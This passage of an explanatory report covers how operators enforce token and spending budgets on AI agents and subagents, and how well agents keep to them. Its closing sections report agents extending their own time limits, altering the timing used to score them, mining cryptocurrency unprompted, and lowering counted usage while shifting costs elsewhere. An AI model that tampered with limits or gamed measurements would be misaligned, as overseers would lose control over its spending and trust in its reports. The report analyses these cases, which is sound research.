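In a similar simulation where only a fifth of the true cost was reported, correcting the program's records against the actual bill after every three calls cut the average overrun from 138 to 22.9 percent. Khan's published software doesn't include this correction. An operator could also avoid the problem by never returning the unused part of a reservation to the budget, but with reservations at six times the true cost, most of the budget would go unused.

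### Dividing a budget among subagents

Budget conservation means that an agent and everything it starts never use more than the agent's own budget. To enforce it, a program can require at every moment that

the agent's own spending + the budgets it has handed out ≤ its budget.

Suppose a coordinating agent starts with $10. It spends $2 and gives two subagents $3 and $4, so it has $1 left and can't give a third subagent $2. If the first subagent finishes after spending $1, its other $2 goes back to the coordinator, which then has $3. The second subagent can start agents of its own, but only out of its $4. Gas passes between Ethereum contracts in much the same way. In Linux control groups, by contrast, the child groups' limits may add up to more than the parent group's limit.

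The coordinator still has to decide how to divide the money. Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10 to 15 percent for coordination and unexpected costs, then dividing the rest equally, by expected difficulty or by what the subagents request. If the coordinator reserves 10 percent of a $10 budget and weights three tasks 1, 2 and 3, the subagents get $1.50, $3 and $4.50. Because forecasts of token use are poor, some subagents will probably run short while others have money left over. Ye and Tan return a finished agent's unused money to a common pool, but this helps only agents that are still working.

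The Agent Contracts system implements these rules. A contract lists an agent's task, the tools it may use, its limits on tokens, time and other resources, and the conditions for success and for stopping. A monitor outside the agent adds up the agent's resource use after each action and halts the agent once it exceeds a limit.

Ye and Tan tested delegation on 50 research topics, with a coordinator dividing up to 100,000 tokens among a researcher, an analyst and a report writer. Ye and Tan found no violations of budget conservation in any run, but this rule only required that the three allocated budgets together not exceed the total. Software that never allocates more than the total will always pass this test, regardless of how much the agents then spend.

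In one of the 50 runs, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. If the allocations had added up to 100,000 and the other two agents had spent theirs in full, the total would have been 116,000. Holding back 15 percent would have covered 15,000 of the extra 16,000 tokens. Ye and Tan acknowledge that their monitor can't stop a single large call from going over budget. If several agents work at once, each can overshoot by one call.

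Checking the budget before each call would close this gap. Khan found that the Agent Contracts software can also refuse calls in advance. In a test with a $0.02 budget, it stayed within the limit, as did his own software and a simple counter. This works only if the programmer adds the check before every call.

### Where the 90 percent saving came from

The best-known result for Agent Contracts is a 90 percent cut in tokens. Ye and Tan gave a pair of agents 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code and the other tested it and asked for corrections. The pair attempted each problem once with a contract and once without:

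| | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | None | 50,000 |
| Maximum rounds | 6 | 3 |
| Average tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The token budget can't explain the saving, because no run with a contract reached its token limit. The variance with a contract was 10.1 million, and a single run of 50,000 tokens among the 70 would have pushed it above 30 million. The contract also limited the number of model calls, and the two arms differed in their maximum number of rounds and in their prompts, which told the agents with a contract what they had left. The experiment can't separate the effects of these measures, but together they prevented the very long runs that made up much of the token use without a contract.

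The lower success rate means the agents solved 37 of the 70 problems instead of 42. Ye and Tan describe the difference as not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but a test on only 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of this size. Whether the saving is worth it depends on the value of a solved problem. At $3 per million tokens, the contract would have saved about 9 cents per problem.

In the 50 delegated runs, report quality also varied much less with contracts, largely because one run without a contract failed completely. When that run is excluded, the variance without contracts was only 1.4 times the variance with them.

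### Checking the plan before the first call

A program can test a plan for delegation before it spends anything. Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, describe a coding system that examines the code it has to change, chooses a suitable team of agents and then checks their budgets. Each budget has six parts, and the subagents' budgets may not add up to more than the coordinator's in any of them. Their example has three subagents:

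| | Rounds | Tool calls | Tokens | Seconds | Retries | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | 15 | 50 | 100,000 | 120 | 2 | 1 |
| Subagent 2 | 5 | 15 | 10,000 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Subagent 3 | 10 | 35 | 50,000 | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 100 | 160,000 | 210 | 5 | 2 |
| Coordinator's budget | 30 | 100 | 500,000 | 300 | 5 | 3 |

The plan passes, but the subagents' budgets take up all the coordinator's rounds and tool calls. The full rule also counts the coordinator's own use, so the coordinator can't do any work itself.

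Talluri and colleagues prove that if every agent in the tree follows this rule, total use can't exceed the budget at the top. An agent without subagents uses at most its own budget. When an agent has subagents, the total is its own use plus theirs. Their use is at most their budgets, so by the rule the total is no more than the agent's budget. The same argument applies at each level up to the top of the tree. Retries don't change the result because they draw on the same budgets.

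The proof assumes that every tool call has a fixed, known cost, that searches of the code end after a limited number of steps, and that an agent always chooses among finitely many actions. It also requires each agent to stay within its own budget, which Talluri and colleagues say their tracker ensures. But the published procedure only checks whether an agent has already reached a limit before it begins another round, so an agent that has used 99,000 of 100,000 tokens can start a call that uses 20,000. The tracker can enforce an exact limit on rounds, since each adds one, but not on tokens. Reserving tokens before each call would keep each agent within its token budget, as the proof requires.

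The assumption of fixed costs fails for language models, whose replies vary in length. Talluri and colleagues say that the guarantee then applies only to the average, so individual runs can still go over budget. They also give an upper bound on the probability of a large overrun when every step has a maximum cost. With 50 steps of up to 6,000 tokens each and a budget of 100,000 tokens, the chance of using twice the budget is at most about 1 in 67,000. For an overrun of 10 percent, the bound is 89 percent, which is too high to be much use.

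Talluri and colleagues' tests show that their method is fast, but not how well it contains agents. A budget check took 0.65 microseconds. The tests used a simplified environment instead of real software projects, and the system completed all five multistep jobs with an average of about 6,000 tokens. The smallest preset budget for a single agent is 10,000 tokens, so these jobs did little to test the limits.

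Checking in advance is still useful for rejecting a plan that allocates too much, but the program has to check again if an agent decides halfway through to start another subagent.

### When two subagents read the same balance

Dividing a budget in advance can leave one subagent with unused money while another runs out. Letting subagents share one balance avoids this but creates a new risk. Suppose two subagents share $0.15, and each is about to make the $0.12 call from the earlier example. This time both replies run to 3,000 tokens, so each call costs $0.105.

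| Step | Subagent A | Subagent B | Recorded balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $0.15, which is enough | | $0.15 |
| 2 | | Reads $0.15, which is enough | $0.15 |
| 3 | Sends its call | Sends its call | $0.15 |
| 4 | Records a cost of $0.105 | | $0.045 |
| 5 | | Records a cost of $0.105 | −$0.06 |

Both subagents checked the balance and followed the rules, but together they spent $0.21. Programmers call this a race condition. It happens easily with AI agents because a model call can take many seconds, during which other subagents still read the old balance.

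The remedy is to check the balance and deduct the reservation in one step that no other subagent can interrupt. Programs do this with a lock, which only one subagent can hold at a time. Subagent A would then lower the balance to $0.03 before B could read it, and the program would refuse B's call. A needs the lock only while it changes the balance, so other subagents don't have to wait for its model call.

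Another approach catches the mistake before the program runs. In the programming language Rust, a programmer can define a value that the program can't copy or use again after passing it on. Khan's Token Budgets software represents a budget as such a value. Splitting a budget uses up the original and creates two smaller ones that add up to the same total. If a programmer tries to give one budget to two subagents, the compiler rejects the program.

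To compare these approaches, Khan had three subagents each try to make one call at the same time. He counted money in units of a thousandth of a cent. In all but the last setup, a call cost 23 units and its estimated maximum cost was 31.

| Setup | Budget | Calls allowed | Units spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
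| Divided budget, copying forbidden | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Divided budget, copying forbidden | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared budget with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

The last setup used a much shorter prompt, so the amount it spent isn't comparable.

With 60 units, the divided budget was safe, but no subagent could start, because each received 20 units and needed 31. The shared counter with a lock allowed one call. If a second subagent had waited until that call was settled, it would have found 37 units, enough for its own reservation. A program that shares a balance should therefore let subagents wait for earlier calls to settle instead of refusing them at once.

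Khan presents these results as a demonstration of the fault, not an estimate of how often it occurs. He wrote the faulty program for this test, and the 30 runs of each setup were nearly identical. The unguarded counter allowed overspending only when three calls together cost more than the budget, so a programmer who tested it with a generous budget would not have noticed the fault. The delegation cases in his catalog of overruns suggest that the problem isn't confined to his test.

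Khan's software limits spending by ordinary subtraction, and in tests with a single agent a four-line counter worked just as well. The ban on copying the budget helps because a program that breaks it won't compile, whereas a programmer using a counter can forget to add a lock. This protection requires Rust, but most of the agent projects in Khan's catalog use Python. It also covers only one running program, so a company that spreads its agents over several servers needs a central service to keep the balance. Khan outlines such a service but has not built it.

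A lock doesn't divide the budget fairly, either. In a test with Rig, Khan let four subagents share a $0.05 budget. They spent $0.04, but calls went to whoever asked first, so the subagents got 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls.

### Charging every ancestor and surviving a crash

A program can combine a shared total with individual limits by counting each agent's use against its own limit and the limit of every agent above it. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) does this in a system that runs agents much as an operating system runs processes. Suppose a coordinator may use 100,000 tokens and each of its two subagents 70,000. If the first subagent uses 60,000, the second can use at most 40,000 before reaching the coordinator's limit. Together, the subagents can't exceed 100,000 tokens, even though their limits add up to 140,000. As with control groups, one subagent can use up tokens that another needs.

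Zhang also deals with crashes. If the operator's program fails after sending a call, it may not know on restarting whether the provider processed the call and billed for it. Sending it again might mean paying twice, or repeating an action such as a purchase. Agent libOS therefore saves a record of the intended action and its reservation in a database before it sends anything. After a restart, it handles the reservation according to what it can establish:

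| What the system can establish | What happens to the reservation |
|---|---|
| The call never started | Returned in full |
| The call finished and its usage is known | Replaced by the actual usage |
| The call may have started, and no usage figure is available | Charged in full |

In the uncertain case, the system doesn't repeat the action automatically. If the $0.12 call from the earlier example were interrupted, its budget would lose the full $0.12, although the provider may have billed $0.075 or nothing. Errors then use up the budget too quickly instead of letting the agent overspend. The same rule would also work for a reply that the operator cancels partway. But a poor connection can exhaust a budget before much work gets done.

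Zhang cautions that the counters in Agent libOS do not measure spending. They record one call even when a connection problem forces the system to send it several times. In Zhang's tests with a real model, 189 recorded calls took 195 attempts, and a provider might bill for some of the six extra attempts.

The tests covered permissions and recovery more than budgets. The system passed all 33 safety tasks and recovered correctly each time Zhang interrupted it, at six points in all. Zhang reports no separate test of whether agents stayed within a token budget. The system also can't track what a program does outside its control, so an agent allowed to run ordinary programs on the machine might use resources that the system doesn't count.

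### Caps on the provider's own servers

All these systems run on the operator's side, where a programming error or an agent with too much access can bypass them. Model providers can refuse requests on their own servers, which an agent can't alter.

OpenAI lets customers set a monthly spending limit for a project. Once spending reaches the limit, requests fail until the next month or until someone raises it. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, the limit takes a moment to take effect, so spending can slightly exceed it. The error codes in OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* show that limits can also apply to an entire organization or a single API key (the password a program uses to reach the service). Requests also fail when a customer runs out of prepaid credit.

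Anthropic caps monthly spending for each class of customer. Its *Rate limits* lists maximums of $500, $1,000 and $200,000, and large customers can negotiate other terms. Customers can set lower limits for their organization or for a workspace, a subdivision of the account. Companies that give their staff access through a central gateway can also limit each developer's spending by day, week or month. According to Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits*, the gateway allows the request that crosses the cap and blocks the next one. Mistral AI's *Usage limits* describes a monthly cap for each workspace.

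| Provider | What the customer can cap | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Organization, project or API key | Month |
| Anthropic, direct access | Organization or workspace | Month |
| Anthropic, through the gateway | Developer, group or organization | Day, week or month |
| Mistral AI | Workspace | Month |

Spend alerts and rate limits don't cap spending. OpenAI's spend alerts send a message but let requests continue, according to its *Rate limits and spend with Terraform*. Rate limits restrict how fast a customer can use the service, so an agent that stays below them can keep spending all month.

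The effect of a spending limit can also change over time. In May 2024, Willison (2024) welcomed a new OpenAI project limit that was described as rejecting requests above it. But a post in the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* quotes a description of the monthly budget as a soft threshold that did not block requests. OpenAI now offers hard limits again. An operator who depends on a cap should test it with a small amount first.

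Payment services for agents can also enforce a limit. Khan describes ATXP, which pays for an agent's requests from a wallet. When the wallet is empty, the service rejects further requests with HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". It can't stop a request already under way from costing more than expected.

These caps are too coarse to replace per-task budgets. If ten agents share a project with a monthly limit of $1,000, one runaway agent can spend it all on the first day and leave the other nine without a model until the next month. An operator can reduce this risk by giving each agent its own API key and limit, but the limit still covers a month, not a task. A provider's cap also excludes spending elsewhere, such as on paid tools or another provider's models.

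Khan recommends combining the provider's cap with the operator's own reservations for each agent within it. With a $5 budget per task, the operator's program would stop the runaway agent at $5. If that program failed, the provider would stop it at about $1,000.

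## Whether agents keep to the budgets they are given

An operator can state a budget in an agent's prompt, enforce one from outside the agent, or do both. Ye and Tan call an external cutoff hard enforcement and a stated budget soft enforcement, because a stated budget works only if the model follows it. A cutoff can leave work half done, so an agent that paced itself and finished a smaller job before the cutoff would have some value. Models pace themselves only partly, and do so better with some resources than with others.

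### Limits stated in a prompt

In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o-mini a word problem, which it answered in 258 tokens with no limit. It used 86 tokens when the prompt asked for fewer than 50, but 157 when the prompt asked for fewer than 10. Token use also rose on college mathematics questions when the limit was too small, which Han and colleagues explain by the model no longer following a limit it can't meet. Realistic limits worked better. When the model first estimated a suitable limit for each question, token use fell by 67 percent on average and accuracy by less than 3 percent.

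Other researchers have trained models to keep to a length. In *SelfBudgeter* (2025), for example, a model first predicts how many tokens it will need and then answers, and the training reward favors correct answers whose length matches the prediction.

These experiments concern single replies, but *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that could keep trying. A small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, tried to repair 136 short Python functions, four times under each condition. After each attempt, it was told how many hidden tests its code had passed. The budget of 1,532 tokens covered about two attempts. In one condition, the prompt included a neutral sentence of similar length instead of stating the budget, because any extra sentence can change a model's behavior.

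| Condition | Problems solved | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget stated, not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Budget enforced, not stated | 53.5% | 630 |
| Budget enforced, neutral sentence added | 60.7% | 602 |
| Budget enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 |

The stated budget had almost no effect on token use. Runs used six times the stated amount on average, and 121 of the 544 continued until they hit a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens. Enforcing the budget silently cut the tokens used per solved problem from 13,720 to 1,179, but the share of problems the agent solved fell by 20 percentage points.

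Telling the agent about an enforced budget helped slightly less than giving it a neutral sentence, so it appears helpful only when compared with saying nothing. A countdown after every attempt also did no better than a neutral line. Nabi and colleagues tried only one neutral sentence at the start of the prompt, and it may not have been entirely neutral because it mentioned automated evaluations.

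The agent also had little to plan. It had enough tokens for two attempts, so it could use the budget information only to write the next attempt more carefully or more briefly. Nabi and colleagues suggest that limits on rounds might work differently, since an agent can count its rounds but can't reliably estimate its tokens.

### Showing the agent its remaining tool calls

Experiments with limits on tool calls have had better results. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages. Each tool had its own call limit, and the run ended when the agent reached either limit. The table shows averages for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching.

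| Allowance per tool | Balance shown | Searches | Pages opened | Correct | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 7.87 | 0.60 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | No | 13.77 | 1.33 | 10.5% | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | No | 14.24 | 1.36 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ |
| 10 | Yes | 8.48 | 1.09 | 12.8% | 6.8¢ |

Raising the allowance from 30 to 100 led agents to run only half a search more per question on average. With the allowance at 30, 9 percent of runs had reached the limit. The others ended earlier because the agent had found a plausible answer or considered itself stuck, so a larger allowance made no difference to them.

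Liu and colleagues' remedy, Budget Tracker, adds a note after each tool result with the number of calls used and remaining. The prompt also includes instructions for spending the budget. With at least 70 percent left, the agent should send three to five varied queries at once and open up to two or three pages. With 10 to 30 percent left, it should send one focused query and open at most one page. The experiments tested the notes and the spending instructions together, so they can't separate the effects of the two. They also had no control condition with neutral text in place of the budget information.

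With the tracker and 10 calls per tool, the agent was about as accurate as with 100 calls and no tracker, and it cost 31 percent less. But it cost 31 percent more than an untracked agent that also had 10 calls. The tracker led the agent to use more of its allowance and to open more pages instead of relying on search snippets.

At 100 calls per tool, accuracy rose for all three models tested on all three sets of search questions, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Several of these gains are within the variation between runs, though chance is an unlikely explanation for nine gains out of nine. The effect was larger on two other kinds of task, especially when the limit was tight:

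| Task and model | Calls allowed | Success without tracker | Success with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

In the software tests that allowed 50 calls, the agent averaged about 46 calls with or without the tracker, at nearly the same cost. Without the tracker, many runs probably reached the limit before the agent submitted a repair. The 18.6-point gain with the tracker is well above the 7.2 points that Nabi and colleagues got from a neutral sentence, so added text alone is unlikely to explain it, although the models and tasks differed.

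Liu and colleagues also built a more elaborate system, BATS. It keeps a plan, checks each proposed answer against the conditions in the question, and uses the remaining calls to investigate further or start again. With 100 calls per tool, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6 to 24.6 percent, but it made about 87 searches per question and cost about $1.10, eleven times as much as the basic agent. On a set of Chinese questions, however, a version of BATS that stopped at its first verified answer cost less than the basic agent at similar accuracy. It reached just over 37 percent for about 23 cents, while running the basic agent repeatedly and taking a majority vote cost more than 50 cents.

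### Newer models still misjudge their spending

An agent that can check its remaining budget may still manage it poorly. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, between 2.6 and 5.6 million items to process, such as pairs of search queries and products. Sending every item to the model would have used far more than the budget of 5 million tokens, so the agents had to build something that used fewer tokens, such as a small trained model or a set of rules. They could check their remaining tokens and time at any point, and their instructions included a warning that the run would end at the limit.

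The token limit still ended 21 of the 60 runs, and in eight of these the agent hadn't delivered the required file. Four of the eight were runs by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run it noted that it should watch the budget, then started a script that sent a long series of requests to the model, and the tokens ran out soon afterward. A script can use up all the remaining tokens in a single step, before the agent has a chance to check its balance again.

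Other agents used far too little of their budgets. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite once read the first 49 lines of a file millions of lines long, mistook them for the whole file and declared the task complete with 99 percent of its tokens left.

Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 interrupted runs, still stating the budget but no longer enforcing a cutoff. Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But 47 of the 60 runs still fell short of what the same models achieved when they judged items one at a time, down from 48. Poor budgeting explains some of the weak results, but most had other causes.

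To pace itself, an agent needs a rough idea of the resources the rest of its task will use. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models on four kinds of task. They then showed each model its own run up to a given turn and asked it to predict a range for the remaining resource use, or say that it couldn't finish within the budget. All five models underestimated more often than they overestimated on every kind of task. Even in the best case, actual use fell within the predicted range only about half the time. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated success as feasible more than 70 percent of the time after 60 percent of the budget was used.

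The late warnings are still useful. Stopping each run the first time the model labeled it impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

### Letting a program set the pace

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, object that BATS relies on the model to regulate itself. In their method, an ordinary program decides how to spend what remains. The agent can pursue several lines of inquiry, and after each step the model scores how much progress that line has made. The program then picks a line to continue at random, with a probability proportional to

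V^(1/r),

where V is the line's score and r is the fraction of the budget left, for tool calls or output tokens, whichever is lower. Suppose two lines have scores of 0.8 and 0.4. With the full budget left, the program picks the better one 67 percent of the time. With half left the figure is 80 percent, and with a quarter left it is 94 percent. The search is broad at first and concentrates on the best lead as the budget runs down. If the calls run out before there is an answer, the program makes the model answer from what it has found.

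Li and colleagues compared their method with majority voting on four sets of questions that require several searches. Using GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, and 5 tool calls, their method answered 33.8 percent correctly and voting 19.4 percent. Voting needed 20 calls to reach 33.4 percent. At 10 calls, the full method reached 38.8 percent, while a version that chose which line to pursue without considering the remaining budget reached 30.9 percent. The budget rule itself therefore improved accuracy substantially, and it did not depend on the model responding to a countdown.

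### Effort settings and task budgets

Model providers now offer both advisory and enforced budgets. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory token allowance for a full run of an agent's loop, covering the model's reasoning, replies, tool calls and tool results. The model sees a countdown of the tokens left, so it can prioritize its work and finish in an orderly way. The feature is in beta on Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic has also recommended it to customers with a cost ceiling "to enforce", but an advisory budget can't enforce a ceiling by itself.

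*Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes an enforced spending limit for agents that run on Anthropic's own platform. The operator sets the limit at list prices, the platform adds up the token costs of every thread in the session, and the session pauses when the total reaches the limit. The operator can then raise or remove it.

Effort settings are less precise because they indicate how thorough the model should be without specifying an amount. Anthropic's setting affects all output, so lower effort also means fewer and shorter tool calls. The default is medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 and high on other models. According to *Reasoning effort*, a guide from Doubleword, another company that hosts models, OpenAI's levels range from "none" to "max", and not every model supports every level.

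Ye and Tan tested effort settings on 50 logic puzzles. The model solved 70 percent with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, and 86 percent with medium effort and a 90-second limit. If timeouts were counted as failures, the deadline rather than the extra reasoning could explain almost all of this difference. With the shorter limit, 26 percent of runs timed out, compared with 10 percent with the longer one, so the model would have solved about 95 percent of the puzzles it finished in time under either setting.

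### Agents that change the limit

The overruns above look like misjudgment. Developers and evaluators have also reported agents that tampered with a limit or a measurement, or used resources for something nobody requested.

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, reported in 2024 that when experiments took too long, its AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments, had tried to extend its time limit instead of making them faster. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that a model had altered the timing used to score it. The developers of ROME, an AI agent, reported that during training the agent had used computing power to mine cryptocurrency without being instructed to.

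One explanation is that the agent treats the limit as an obstacle to finishing its task. This fits the AI Scientist well, since more time would have helped the experiment it was running. It fits METR's case less well, because altering the timing gained the model a better score but no extra time or computing power. One would expect that behavior if training had rewarded results regardless of how the model obtained them.

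Of these cases, the cryptocurrency mining comes closest to pursuing resources for their own sake, because the task didn't need it. But the agent may have just come across an action that training had not yet discouraged, and one report isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. There is also some evidence against a general drive to acquire resources, since Liu and colleagues' basic agent used 14 of its 100 searches and Flash-Lite left nearly all its tokens unused. This evidence is weak because neither experiment gave the agent a reason to hoard.

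Experiments could distinguish between the explanations. An agent that is merely persistent should not tamper with the time limit when it can easily finish within it. If agents tamper because training rewards only success, penalizing tampering during training should make it rarer. An agent that seeks resources for their own sake might try to get more even when its task is easy or already complete. The three reports describe incidents and do not make these comparisons.

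### When the count becomes the target

If training or an operator rewards a low count, an agent can lower the count without using fewer resources. Lin and colleagues had a related problem when they trained a small model to forecast remaining budgets. When they used only rewards, without first training it on worked examples, the model either called every task impossible or exploited the scoring by producing output in an invalid format.

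There is less evidence that agents move work to resources the budget doesn't count. In Liu and colleagues' customer-service test with 10 calls allowed, the tracker reduced tool calls from 6.29 to 5.38 per task, while the cost rose from 2.64 to 2.72 cents. The agent may have replaced some calls with more reasoning, but the tracker's own text also uses tokens, and the cost increase is small.

The shift from tokens to machine time was clearer in *Agent in a Bottle*, where it was the purpose of the exercise. The agents usually built programs or small models that needed no further tokens and ran them on the graphics processor provided, which had a separate ten-hour limit. An operator who capped only tokens would have seen low token costs but an unexpectedly high bill for machine time.

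Li and colleagues' budget omits failed tool calls and input tokens. Input often makes up most of an agent's bill, so using a quarter as many counted calls may not cut the cost to a quarter, though they don't suggest that their method exploits these omissions. Liu and colleagues closed one such gap by counting each query, even when the agent sends several in one call. They also reported a combined cost in money, pricing tokens at the provider's rates and each tool use at a tenth of a cent.

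The claim that agents would deliberately look for uncounted resources so far rests mainly on argument. People did so with Ethereum's storage refunds once it was profitable. An agent that reads a limit in its prompt has little opportunity to discover what the meter doesn't count, whereas training repeats the task many times and can reinforce whatever lowers the count. An operator who trains or selects agents for low token use should therefore also track tool fees, machine time and the quality of the results. Quality matters because an agent can also go too far in reducing what it really consumes. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) points out that an agent that always chooses the cheapest tool will be wrong whenever that tool doesn't provide enough evidence.
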